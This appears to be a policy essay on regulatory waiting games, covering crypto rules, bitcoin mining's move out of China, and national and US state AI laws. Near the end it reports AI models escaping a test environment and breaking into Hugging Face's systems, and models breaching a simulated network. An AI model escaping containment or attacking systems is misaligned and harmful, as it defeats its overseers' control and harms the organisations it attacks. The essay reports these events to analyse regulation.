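The evidence that strict rules attract money is weaker than it looks. The count includes friendly measures, such as tax exemptions and sandboxes, and Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure how clear the rules are. They also found that crypto lobbying was linked to more regulation, especially in financial centres, so the expectation of a boom could have produced both the rules and the funding. An earlier summary published by SUERF, a European network of central bankers and economists, said that funding "roughly triples", while the final version puts the increase at 30 percent.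 New York had issued only two licences by late 2016, so investors could seldom have relied on a licence as a sign of quality.

The departures and the new funding are compatible. A costly licence may drive away small exchanges that can do without New York, while investors may feel safer backing the companies that remain because the rules are written down. New Yorkers lost access to some services even if the state's start-ups gained.

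Other states did not rush to copy New York. Wyoming wrote much more permissive laws, and in 2020 it gave Kraken a special bank charter. New York made its licence easier to get that year, but small start-ups still struggled to afford it, according to Carlton Fields' *New York's Relaxed BitLicense Could Still Take Lessons From Wyoming's Permissive Approach*.

California comes closest to having waited and then followed. In September 2022 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a crypto licensing bill as premature and said that the state should first consider its own research and forthcoming federal action. Two months later FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, collapsed with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. Newsom signed a similar law in October 2023. The law lets California give a conditional licence to companies that already hold New York's BitLicense, so the state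 did use New York's work. But New York had already been issuing licences for seven years when Newsom vetoed the first bill, so the collapse of FTX better explains his change of mind.

### Japan and Malta

Japan also legislated after a disaster. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, went bankrupt in February 2014 after losing about 850,000 bitcoins, though it later found 200,000 of them. In 2016 Japan passed a law, effective April 2017, that required exchanges to register and to keep customers' assets separate from their own.

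Japan's first rules for crypto exchanges were not strict enough. In January 2018 thieves stole about $530 million in digital currency from Coincheck, an exchange that was operating while the regulator considered its application. Japan then tightened its inspections and its rules on storage. When FTX failed in 2022, customers of its Japanese branch could start withdrawing their money within about three months, while most other customers had to wait until 2025. Their earlier access is some of the clearest evidence that any early crypto rule worked, and Japan developed its rules mainly by learning from its own failures.

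The same rules drove some business away. In March 2018 Japan's regulator warned Binance, then one of the largest exchanges, for serving Japanese customers without registering. Binance announced the same day that it would open an office in Malta, whose prime minister publicly welcomed it. Malta passed three crypto laws that July and promoted itself as "Blockchain Island", named for the technology that records crypto transactions.

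Malta hoped to win *A*, the gain from leading, before larger countries had rules. But companies that could move there quickly could also avoid committing to Malta. In February 2020 the Maltese regulator announced that Binance had no licence to operate from Malta. A country that attracts a business by regulating first may keep it only as long as the business finds it convenient to stay, especially if the business needs no factory or laboratory.

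### European and American federal rules

The EU began writing a crypto law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), after Facebook announced plans for a digital currency in 2019. Facebook abandoned the currency before launching it, so fear of a powerful entrant prompted the law, rather than a disaster. MiCA became law in 2023, and most of its rules for exchanges took effect at the end of 2024.

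A crypto company licensed in one EU member state can serve all 27, so it has a reason to look for the most lenient regulator. Malta issued some of the first licences. In July 2025 the EU's securities authority found that Malta should have examined one company more thoroughly before licensing it, and two months later French, Italian and Austrian regulators asked for central supervision of the largest firms. A common rule removes much of the advantage of moving between member states, but only if they all enforce it in much the same way.

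MiCA drove at least one major product out of the European market. Tether, which issues the most widely used stablecoin (a digital currency meant to keep a fixed value), did not seek a licence, so exchanges stopped offering its coin to European customers. Circle, its main rival, got a licence in France in 2024. As with the BitLicense, the firms that stayed gained customers from those that left.

The United States passed its first major federal crypto law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It covers stablecoins meant for payments and takes effect by 18 January 2027. Issuers must hold a dollar in cash or other safe assets for every dollar of coins they issue, publish their reserves monthly, and pay no interest to holders. Foreign issuers can sell in the United States only if their home country has comparable rules and they meet other conditions, so issuers that want American customers cannot avoid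 regulation by moving abroad.

Congress may have learned from earlier rules. New York had set similar reserve requirements in June 2022, a month after the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed, and MiCA also bans interest. But full reserves are an obvious rule, and Congress might have required them without these examples. A change in politics fits the timing better than learning does. Congress did not act in the two years after TerraUSD and FTX failed, then passed the law within months of an election in which the crypto industry had spent over $130 million and a president friendly to it had won. The House passed a wider bill on crypto trading in the same month as the stablecoin law.

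### How bitcoin miners left China

Bitcoin mining is the only case with an estimate of how much activity moved and where it went. Miners use specialised computers to compete to add transactions to bitcoin's public record, and the winner receives new bitcoins. They have no customers to stay close to and can work anywhere with cheap electricity and an internet connection. In mid-2021 China banned the industry, citing financial stability and energy conservation.

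The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group, estimated each country's share of the world's crypto mining power from data that groups of miners supplied.

| | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46.0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

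*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs 2021) shows that China had already lost much of its share of bitcoin mining before the ban. Its share fell by 75.5 percentage points between 2019 and August 2021, but 29.5 of those points were lost before the ban, so comparing only the two dates overstates the ban's effect. That effect was still large. The whole network lost 38 percent of its computing power in June 2021, which roughly matched China's share, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021).

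By late December the network had almost recovered. Miners had shipped some of their machines abroad, and others had bought new ones, though the data do not show how many machines were moved and how many were new. Most of the mining resumed elsewhere within six months, whereas the apps that developers dropped because of the GDPR may never have been made.

Some of the miners had probably never left China. The country's reported share of Bitcoin mining jumped from zero to 22.3 percent in September 2021. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) considers it unlikely that so many machines found new hidden sites in one month. More probably, many miners had kept working in secret, first hiding their location behind foreign internet connections and later growing confident enough to use Chinese ones. If so, the data exaggerated both the miners' departure and their return.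 The data also cover only about a third of the network, and a miner's internet address may give a false location. Germany and Ireland appeared to have substantial shares, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

Later estimates suggest that mining continues in China despite the ban. China had 14 percent of the world's mining power in October 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025), and 12.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). Both estimates come from an industry index whose methods differ from Cambridge's, so small differences from Cambridge's figures mean little. The network has also grown about fivefold since January 2022, so China's mining power has almost tripled even though its share has fallen.

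The Chinese case shows how fast an industry can move, but it is a poor measure of what a government loses by regulating, because China wanted the miners to stop and a ban gives a company far more reason to leave than a reporting duty does. The ban also pushed many miners to Kazakhstan, which then suffered power shortages. Kazakhstan had been able to watch China struggle with the industry for years, but it raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered operators only after its own grid failed.

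### What frontier AI shares with each

The cases differ most in what held each activity in place.

| Activity | What held it in place | What happened under strict or uncertain rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | University scientists and costly laboratories | A few researchers left Cambridge, but companies came |
| Modified crops | Farmland and access to buyers | European field trials fell sharply and BASF moved its headquarters |
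| Embryo research | Scientists, clinics and public funding | Pedersen left the United States for a clearer system |
| Crypto exchanges | Customers | Smaller exchanges dropped New York, and Binance turned to Malta |
| Bitcoin mining | Cheap electricity | Reported activity in China fell to zero, then partly returned |

Frontier AI, like early biotechnology, has few developers, and they depend on scarce specialists. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, where many of those specialists live. A developer that left to avoid a state law would risk losing staff to rivals that stayed. But with so few developers, each departure would matter more. New York lost ten crypto firms and kept the most important, whereas a jurisdiction with two frontier developers could lose half its industry if one left.

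Like the crypto companies that stayed in New York, the developers can also afford to comply. Small firms led the departures in 2015, but California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with high revenue. A similar exodus of start-ups is therefore less likely, unless the costs reach them indirectly.

Data centres are harder to classify. Their chips are portable, like mining machines, but the centres also need buildings, cooling and a lot of reliable power. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, and are converting sites they already have. The land and power supply stay in place when the machines are replaced, which makes it easier for a country to keep its existing data centres.

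Like Biogen's laboratory in 1980, the next data centre can go elsewhere until construction starts but is almost impossible to move afterwards. A government that might tighten its rules once the building is finished could lose the investment even if its current rules are light. For this kind of investment, a credible promise to keep the rules stable may reduce *F* more than weakening them would.

AI services can also reach customers from abroad, as crypto exchanges do. A developer that dislikes a rule on sales can refuse to serve the market, as Kraken did in New York, but a large market is harder to give up. Binance left Japan for Malta but wanted to keep its American customers, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking US law and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. The government of a large market can therefore enforce its rules against a company based almost anywhere, as long as the company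 wants to do business in that market.

Models that anyone can download are an exception. Once a developer publishes one, users can copy it across borders, as Brazilian farmers did with Argentine soybeans, even if the developer leaves the market. A rule on sales would do little to protect a country from such a model, and a rule that applied before publication would work only where developers build such models.

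## Are national governments waiting for one another on AI?

National governments moved to regulate AI fairly soon. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and China had binding rules for generative AI within nine months of that release. If governments are waiting for one another, either only the later ones are waiting, or all of them are holding back from stricter rules than these.

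| | Main step | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| China | Rules for recommendation algorithms (March 2022), synthetic media (January 2023) and generative AI (August 2023) | Labelling rules followed in September 2025 |
| EU | AI Act proposed in April 2021, enacted in June 2024 | Duties for general-purpose models have been enforceable since August 2026; duties for high-risk systems will start late |
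| Canada | Bill proposed in June 2022 | The bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| UK | Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules | No AI law followed, but ministers proposed a narrower clause in October 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
| Japan | AI promotion law passed in May 2025 | Fully in force since September 2025, without penalties |

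### China had its own reasons

Under China's 2023 rules, a company whose AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. This is close to a licence, but the assessment mainly covers the political content of a chatbot's answers, not catastrophic risk.

China shows almost none of the signs of waiting. Its government wanted to control online speech whatever other countries did, and it had little to lose by acting alone. American developers did not officially offer their chatbots in China, so Chinese developers could not lose customers at home to unregulated foreign rivals.

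China's regulator learned from objections at home before any other country had results. Its first draft, in April 2023, would have required AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version, three months later, asked companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems that the public cannot use. The regulator also called the rules "interim", which makes them easier to replace. A general AI law was on the Chinese cabinet's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

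Democracies can learn little from China's censorship of chatbots, but more from its labelling rules. Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden marks in the files. A similar EU marking duty began in August 2026, but systems already on the market had until December to comply. The official reason was that companies needed time to adapt. European legislators could have looked at almost a year of Chinese experience by then, but they did not mention it.

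### What the EU postponed

The EU wanted to lead on AI regulation. When member governments adopted the AI Act in 2024, their council announced that the law "can set a global standard", as Crum recounts. On its web page *AI Act*, the European Commission still presents the law as giving Europe "a leading role globally". A government in a preemption race would have this motive, although officials have an obvious reason to describe their own law this way.

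The release of ChatGPT, a shock common to all governments, explains part of the EU's AI Act better than a race between governments does. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Parliament and the member governments added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service. ChatGPT came out in the middle of those negotiations and made such models very hard to leave out.

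In 2026 the EU changed the timetable. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots, will begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the text published by the European Parliament (2026), its members approved the change on 16 June. The regulation itself is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. (The research service's timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, which is earlier than the Parliament's own vote.)

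Europe delayed parts of its AI law but kept the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, which cover frontier AI. Under that timetable, enforcement starts in August 2026.

The EU's official reasons for the delay were practical. Companies were supposed to have harmonised standards to follow, technical documents that spell out what the law requires, and a company that meets them is presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would oversee the rules.

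The EU also had political reasons to delay. European companies wanted relief, and the American commerce secretary had tied tariff cuts to changes in digital rules. Political pressure may have made legislators more willing to accept a long delay, but the official explanation, that companies lacked instructions, better fits what the EU postponed. If American pressure or fear of investment flight had been the main cause, the obvious rules to postpone would have been those for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on large American developers. The EU instead postponed the rules that companies had no instructions for following. General-purpose models also lack standards, but the Commission had published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers could use instead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and Meta refused.

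Legislators also used early experience with the act. Since February 2025, the act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The 2026 regulation replaced this with a duty to support staff in learning about AI, because companies had reported that the original rule was a burden and did not suit all of them. The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that make fake nude images of real people without their consent. One would hope for this kind of learning from staggered experimentation, but the EU was learning from its own law. The regulation's recitals, in which legislators explain their reasons, mention no other country's AI law.

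Raposo (2026) is more critical in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only provide more time. If so, a government watching Europe has learned that the standards take longer to write than expected, but it must wait until at least 2028 to see whether companies can operate under the rules.

### Who copied Europe

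CEPA gives several reasons why few countries have followed the EU. Its AI Act combines product safety checks, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a way that is hard to copy. The EU also moved before international bodies had agreed on an approach, and its rules for high-risk AI make companies pay for assessments before they have sold anything. Almost all governments agree that privacy needs protection, but many expect AI to bring more benefits than risks.

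Norway is adopting the EU's AI Act mainly because it belongs to the European Economic Area and has to take on most EU single-market law. Switzerland, which has no such obligation, rejected the EU's approach in favour of smaller changes to its existing laws. In late 2024, Brazil's Senate approved a bill with risk categories similar to the EU's and sent it to the lower house, after industry had persuaded senators to weaken some of the rules for high-risk systems.

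Canada's bill shows that a government may copy another's AI rules before there are results to learn from. The Canadian government proposed its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, when the EU's version was still a draft. The bill would have regulated "high-impact" systems, a category much like the EU's "high-risk" systems, but left ministers to define it later. It spent more than two years in Parliament as part of a larger privacy bill and died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. Gridlock and political timing explain the bill's failure better than a decision to wait for European results.

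Canada's next government did use an argument for waiting. In June 2025 the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. He pointed out that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept any constraint. But Solomon also wanted Canadian companies to grow faster, which would have been a reason to avoid strict rules even if other countries had them.

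South Korea seems to have borrowed selectively, taking the categories in its AI law from Europe and the threshold for the most powerful models from America. Its Basic Act has a category of "high-impact" AI, as Canada's bill did, and requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. But it does not require an outside audit, and the highest fine is 30 million won, which CEPA puts at about €21,000. For the most powerful models, the government set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the same as in California's law and a 2023 American executive order, and ten times the EU's figure.

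The Korean government also promised not to fine anyone for at least a year after the law took effect in January 2026, to give companies time to prepare. It could therefore learn from at least five months of European enforcement before its own fines can begin. But the delay is weak evidence that South Korea is afraid of acting alone, because a frontier developer would hardly notice a fine of €21,000.

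Japan considered a stricter AI law than the one it passed. In February 2024 a panel of the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed binding duties for developers of the most powerful models, with penalties. The law that passed 15 months later sets up a national AI strategy and asks companies to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses and publish its findings but cannot fine anyone. Ministers were worried that Japan was behind other countries in using and investing in AI. A sincere belief that strict rules were unnecessary, or would widen that gap, explains the change at least as well as waiting for other governments does.

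None of these governments could have learned much from the EU's results. South Korea passed its law seven months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, and Japan did so two months before. They could read the AI Act and hear companies complain about it, but they could not see how it worked in practice.

This complicates Crum's "experimentalist" reading, in which governments learn from one another and may eventually converge on what works. Crum contrasts this reading with the Brussels effect but treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Crum expects governments to try several approaches to AI because its risks are much less certain than those of privacy and defamation, which were familiar problems when the EU regulated them online. AI companies may also welcome some regulation because customers will not trust their products without it.

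The Korean law fits the selective copying that Crum describes, and CEPA is right that few countries have adopted the EU's whole approach. But the copying came before the EU's law had produced results, and there is little sign so far that the EU has learned from anyone else. If Crum is right, South Korea and others will begin to amend their laws in response to European enforcement, which only became possible in August 2026. CEPA mentions that the EU's law could also spread after a serious accident, when politicians in a hurry might adopt it because it is the most complete text available, whether or not it had worked in Europe.

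### Britain's promised law

Britain comes closest to openly admitting that it is waiting. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the research group GovAI, describes the country as less cautious than the EU but more willing to address risks than the United States. In 2022 the Conservative government asked existing regulators to regulate AI lightly in their own fields. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans, said only that ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation and announced no AI bill.

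The law never appeared. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it while they tried to align Britain with the new Trump administration. In September 2026 a government spokesperson conceded that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026). That month, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that governments rather than technology companies should take the biggest decisions about AI, and he planned to pursue global rules when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (*UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, Koopman, 2026).

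The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a different reason not to legislate. He said that Britain had in effect already banned "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, because copyright law made it illegal to build a leading language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The lawyer John Buyers told Tech Policy Press, a news site, that this overstated the law, since a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but does not usually commit a crime. In Britain's best-known AI case, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about how Stability AI had trained an image generator because there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Even an actual ban on training in Britain would not keep out models trained elsewhere.

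The UK government gave a similar reason for rejecting an emergency "kill switch" in September 2026. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available abroad. This is a reason for governments to act together, rather than to wait and learn from one another. If a national rule cannot work, watching another country try one will not make it more attractive.

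On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the clearest reason for waiting when he told the BBC that a law might mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models", and that no single country could pass one on its own. He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, adds that officials feared a new regulator might jeopardise the AI Security Institute's early access to models. American developers voluntarily give this access to the institute, a government body that tests leading models.

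In the model, this is a claim that *F*, the loss from acting alone, is large. Britain would lose access to products rather than lose companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Britain has no leading developer of its own and depends on foreign models. Officials' worry about the institute concerns another possible loss, which the model leaves out. A disclosure law normally gives a government more information, but if developers responded to a British law by ending their voluntary cooperation, the government might know less about new models than it does now.

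Reynolds's argument is much stronger against some laws than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have to follow the EU's rules for general-purpose models. If Britain copied those rules, a developer would have little to gain by leaving, because it would already be doing the work for a much larger market. A duty to pass an independent test before every release would go beyond what the EU requires, and it could delay a launch. Britain would have good reason to want the United States to adopt a rule like that first, since most of the developers are there. The fear of losing access therefore explains why Britain has not required such tests, but it does not explain why Britain has no law at all.

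Reynolds also had doubts unrelated to other countries. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear. Liam Byrne, an MP in Reynolds's Labour Party, disagreed with him about access, arguing that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

### The October clause

On 19 October, seven weeks before Reynolds spoke, the same government sought powers over foreign AI developers through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with attacks on essential services. According to Smith (2026), in the critical opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests themselves, and penalise those that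 refused. The powers could apply to a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

Ministers would hardly have proposed this clause if they believed that any legal step would end Britain's access to frontier models. Smith objects to the clause for the same reason Reynolds later objected to a general law, that Britain cannot risk slowing its own access to American models. The government evidently thought cybersecurity was worth that risk.

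The two positions are easier to reconcile when one considers when the duties would begin. The clause mostly gives ministers powers, and the detailed rules would come later, after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A developer has little reason to withdraw from Britain over a power that ministers may never use, and the government would no longer need to pass a new law in an emergency. This is better than waiting and doing nothing, because the option to act later is only valuable if the government can use it.

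The timing of the clause suggests that it was a response to a shock rather than to another government's example. In the weeks before, news organisations had reported that AI agents from American developers had attacked government websites or systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) had announced a wider set of measures. The clause covers the kind of danger that had just been in the news, and nobody seems to have justified it by citing a foreign law that had worked.

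Britain is therefore partly in a waiting game. Its governing party promised binding rules, its officials still see serious risks, and a senior minister says it cannot act alone. But its government is also divided over what a law should do, wants to stay close to Washington, and has been willing to act alone on a narrower problem. The statement deserves some weight because Reynolds pointed to a specific loss, but a minister who simply preferred not to regulate would say the same thing.

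Britain's institute tests models before release, so Britain could discourage other governments from regulating by holding back itself, like the well-informed investor in Wagner's model. Those governments would be wrong to read its inaction as good news, because the institute had just reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network, and Reynolds gave access as the reason for holding back.

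### Do developers keep their models out of Europe?

There is some evidence on the loss that Reynolds fears. Smith cites GovAI research which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. Smith blames regulation for the British delays, but Britain had no AI law that could have caused them.

Britain inherited data protection rules from the EU, and these could delay a launch. Some companies may also treat Britain and the EU as a single region, so that European rules delay British releases. If neither were true, and the AI Act explained the whole difference between 7 and 11 percent, it would affect 4 releases in every 100. But the EU also has stricter competition rules for large platforms, which have delayed some products. The AI Act's share could therefore be smaller, or it could be larger if the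 Act also caused some of the British delays.

The figures also do not show how much the delays mattered. Waiting a few weeks for a minor model does much less harm than waiting a year for the best one. Still, developers released 89 percent of their models in the EU without a delay, even though the EU has the most demanding AI law of any large democratic market. This is only partly reassuring for Britain, because a developer would give up far fewer customers by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU.

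### Investment in AI

Stanford University's AI Index estimates private investment in AI companies. It is hard to tell from such figures whether AI laws drive away capital, because investment differs so much between countries for other reasons.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $67.2 billion | $109.1 billion | 62% |
| China | $7.8 billion | $9.3 billion | 19% |
| United Kingdom | $3.8 billion | $4.5 billion | About a fifth |

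Investment grew at about the same rate in China, which had binding rules, as in Britain, which had none, and both fell further behind the United States. A country can therefore fall behind even without an AI law. Much of the American increase came from a few very large deals with companies such as xAI and OpenAI.

Investment in Europe also began to fall while the AI Act was still a draft. Between 2022 and 2023, it fell by 14 percent in the EU and Britain combined, while it rose by 22 percent in the United States. Investors might have been expecting the Act, but most of the measured fall in investment after the GDPR became law came only when that law began to apply two years later. Investment in China fell much more in 2023, by 44 percent, but the country's economy and its crackdown on technology companies are at least as likely to explain the fall as its AI rules.

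Capital and energy account for much of the gap. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi calculated that the EU raised 5 percent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 percent in the United States. European companies also paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Expensive electricity matters more for AI than for most software because training and running large models uses so much. The AI Act caused neither problem, and both would probably remain if the EU repealed it.

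In July 2025 the chief executive of Mistral, a French company that is the EU's best-known developer of large models, joined other business leaders in asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. The act's duties for general-purpose models still began in August, and in September Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines. The new duties had not prevented the company from raising money. But its main investor was European, and the investors who pulled back after the GDPR were mainly American. Mistral might have raised more, or on better terms, without the act.

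Europe has too few frontier developers for economists to repeat the studies that compared thousands of start-ups before and after the GDPR. They could learn more from companies that make high-risk systems, such as hiring software, because investors unexpectedly found out in November 2025 that these companies' duties under the EU's AI Act would probably start much later than planned. If the act had been putting investors off, funding for these companies should have risen afterwards compared with funding for other European AI companies. If it didn't, either the rules had never mattered much to investors or a delay was not enough to reassure them.

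## Are American states running staggered experiments on AI?

California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026. New York and Illinois copied most of California's text and changed parts of it, which resembles a staggered experiment, but they did so before anyone knew much about how California's law worked in practice. Colorado replaced its law, which covered automated decisions instead of frontier models, before any of its duties took effect.

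### From SB 1047 to SB 315

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have made developers test their largest models before release and keep the ability to shut them down. It would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition, and eight of California's members of Congress intervened, which is unusual for a state bill (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

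Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", as quoted by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) came out the following June and emphasised transparency. California therefore waited for research it had commissioned rather than for another government's results, and SB 53 came one year after the veto.

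| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue above which the heaviest duties apply | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
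| Main duties | Test models and be able to shut them down | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | Yearly |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
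| Start | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits a year later |

SB 53 kept the safety plan from SB 1047 and dropped the shutdown requirement. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. The bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

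New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a rewrite that copies SB 53's wording in many places, including most of the opening statement of the legislature's beliefs (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*). California's text became the template because it was signed into law first.

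Hochul never publicly explained the change. Phillips-Robins and Singer think she probably saw SB 53's approach as less likely to provoke the industry. If so, New York did learn from California, but what it learned was which rules a governor could sign without strong industry opposition.

Illinois drew on both New York's and California's approaches. It adopted New York's reporting deadline and penalties, and it went further than California in protecting employees who report problems by requiring an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. It also brought back the yearly audits that California had twice considered. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan, which is weak evidence against the idea that frontier AI laws spread only because Democrats control the states that pass them.

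### What could Illinois have learned by July 2026?

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act before California's SB 53 took effect. Illinois had slightly more evidence. Its legislature finished work on SB 315 at the end of May 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). By then developers had published their safety plans, but California had not yet published a summary of incident reports.

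The one public dispute had begun in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety plan. Fortune (2026) reported that the group's founder called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company write the plan it must follow. The plan's wording was arguably unclear, and the attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the law.

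The dispute is a good argument for audits, since outsiders had no reliable way to check whether OpenAI had kept its promises. But the argument predates the dispute. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that California would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. Illinois could have added audits for this reason even if SB 53 had never applied to anyone.

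The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a long review of SB 53 in November 2026, a year after the law passed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it makes developers disclose what they know about risks before governments settle on stricter rules. Much of the review is advice on choices California still has to make, such as how detailed a safety plan should be and how officials should sort incident reports. So ten months after the duties began, the main lessons were about how to run such a law. It was still unknown whether the law makes a catastrophe less likely, and it may remain unknown for years.

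The three laws also may not be truly separate experiments. CSIS found that legislators in different states coordinated their bills, and that the same companies, campaign groups and academics advised several governments at once. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the California report and helped to lead work on the EU's code of practice. Shared advisers can spread mistakes as quickly as good ideas, so agreement among laws that the same people helped to write is weak evidence that the rules are right.

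CSIS is more positive, and describes the states as laboratories that have tried a variety of approaches. This is true of their bills, and the states have learned that a bill requiring a published safety plan passes while one with a shutdown requirement fails. But they can't learn from a vetoed bill whether its rule would have worked.

### The hack that SB 53 missed

California's SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, two or three weeks after Illinois copied its definitions. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. California officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold.

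The threshold is high because SB 53 mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause major economic damage, and model deception that materially raises catastrophic risk. A theft of confidential data may not meet any of these conditions. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states wrote to OpenAI demanding answers. Iowa has no frontier AI law, so it had to ask for information that a better-drafted law would have required OpenAI to provide.

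Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, said Newsom should have signed the first, SB 1047. That bill might well have covered the attack, since it defined an incident to include a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

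California responded within weeks. In September Newsom signed a law that has the state certify independent organisations to review AI systems for safety risks. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) calls this the first such framework in the nation, although CSIS had reported in June that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted the same model. The order also told state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that one of these is a version of the "kill switch" Newsom vetoed two years earlier. In November the state published its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

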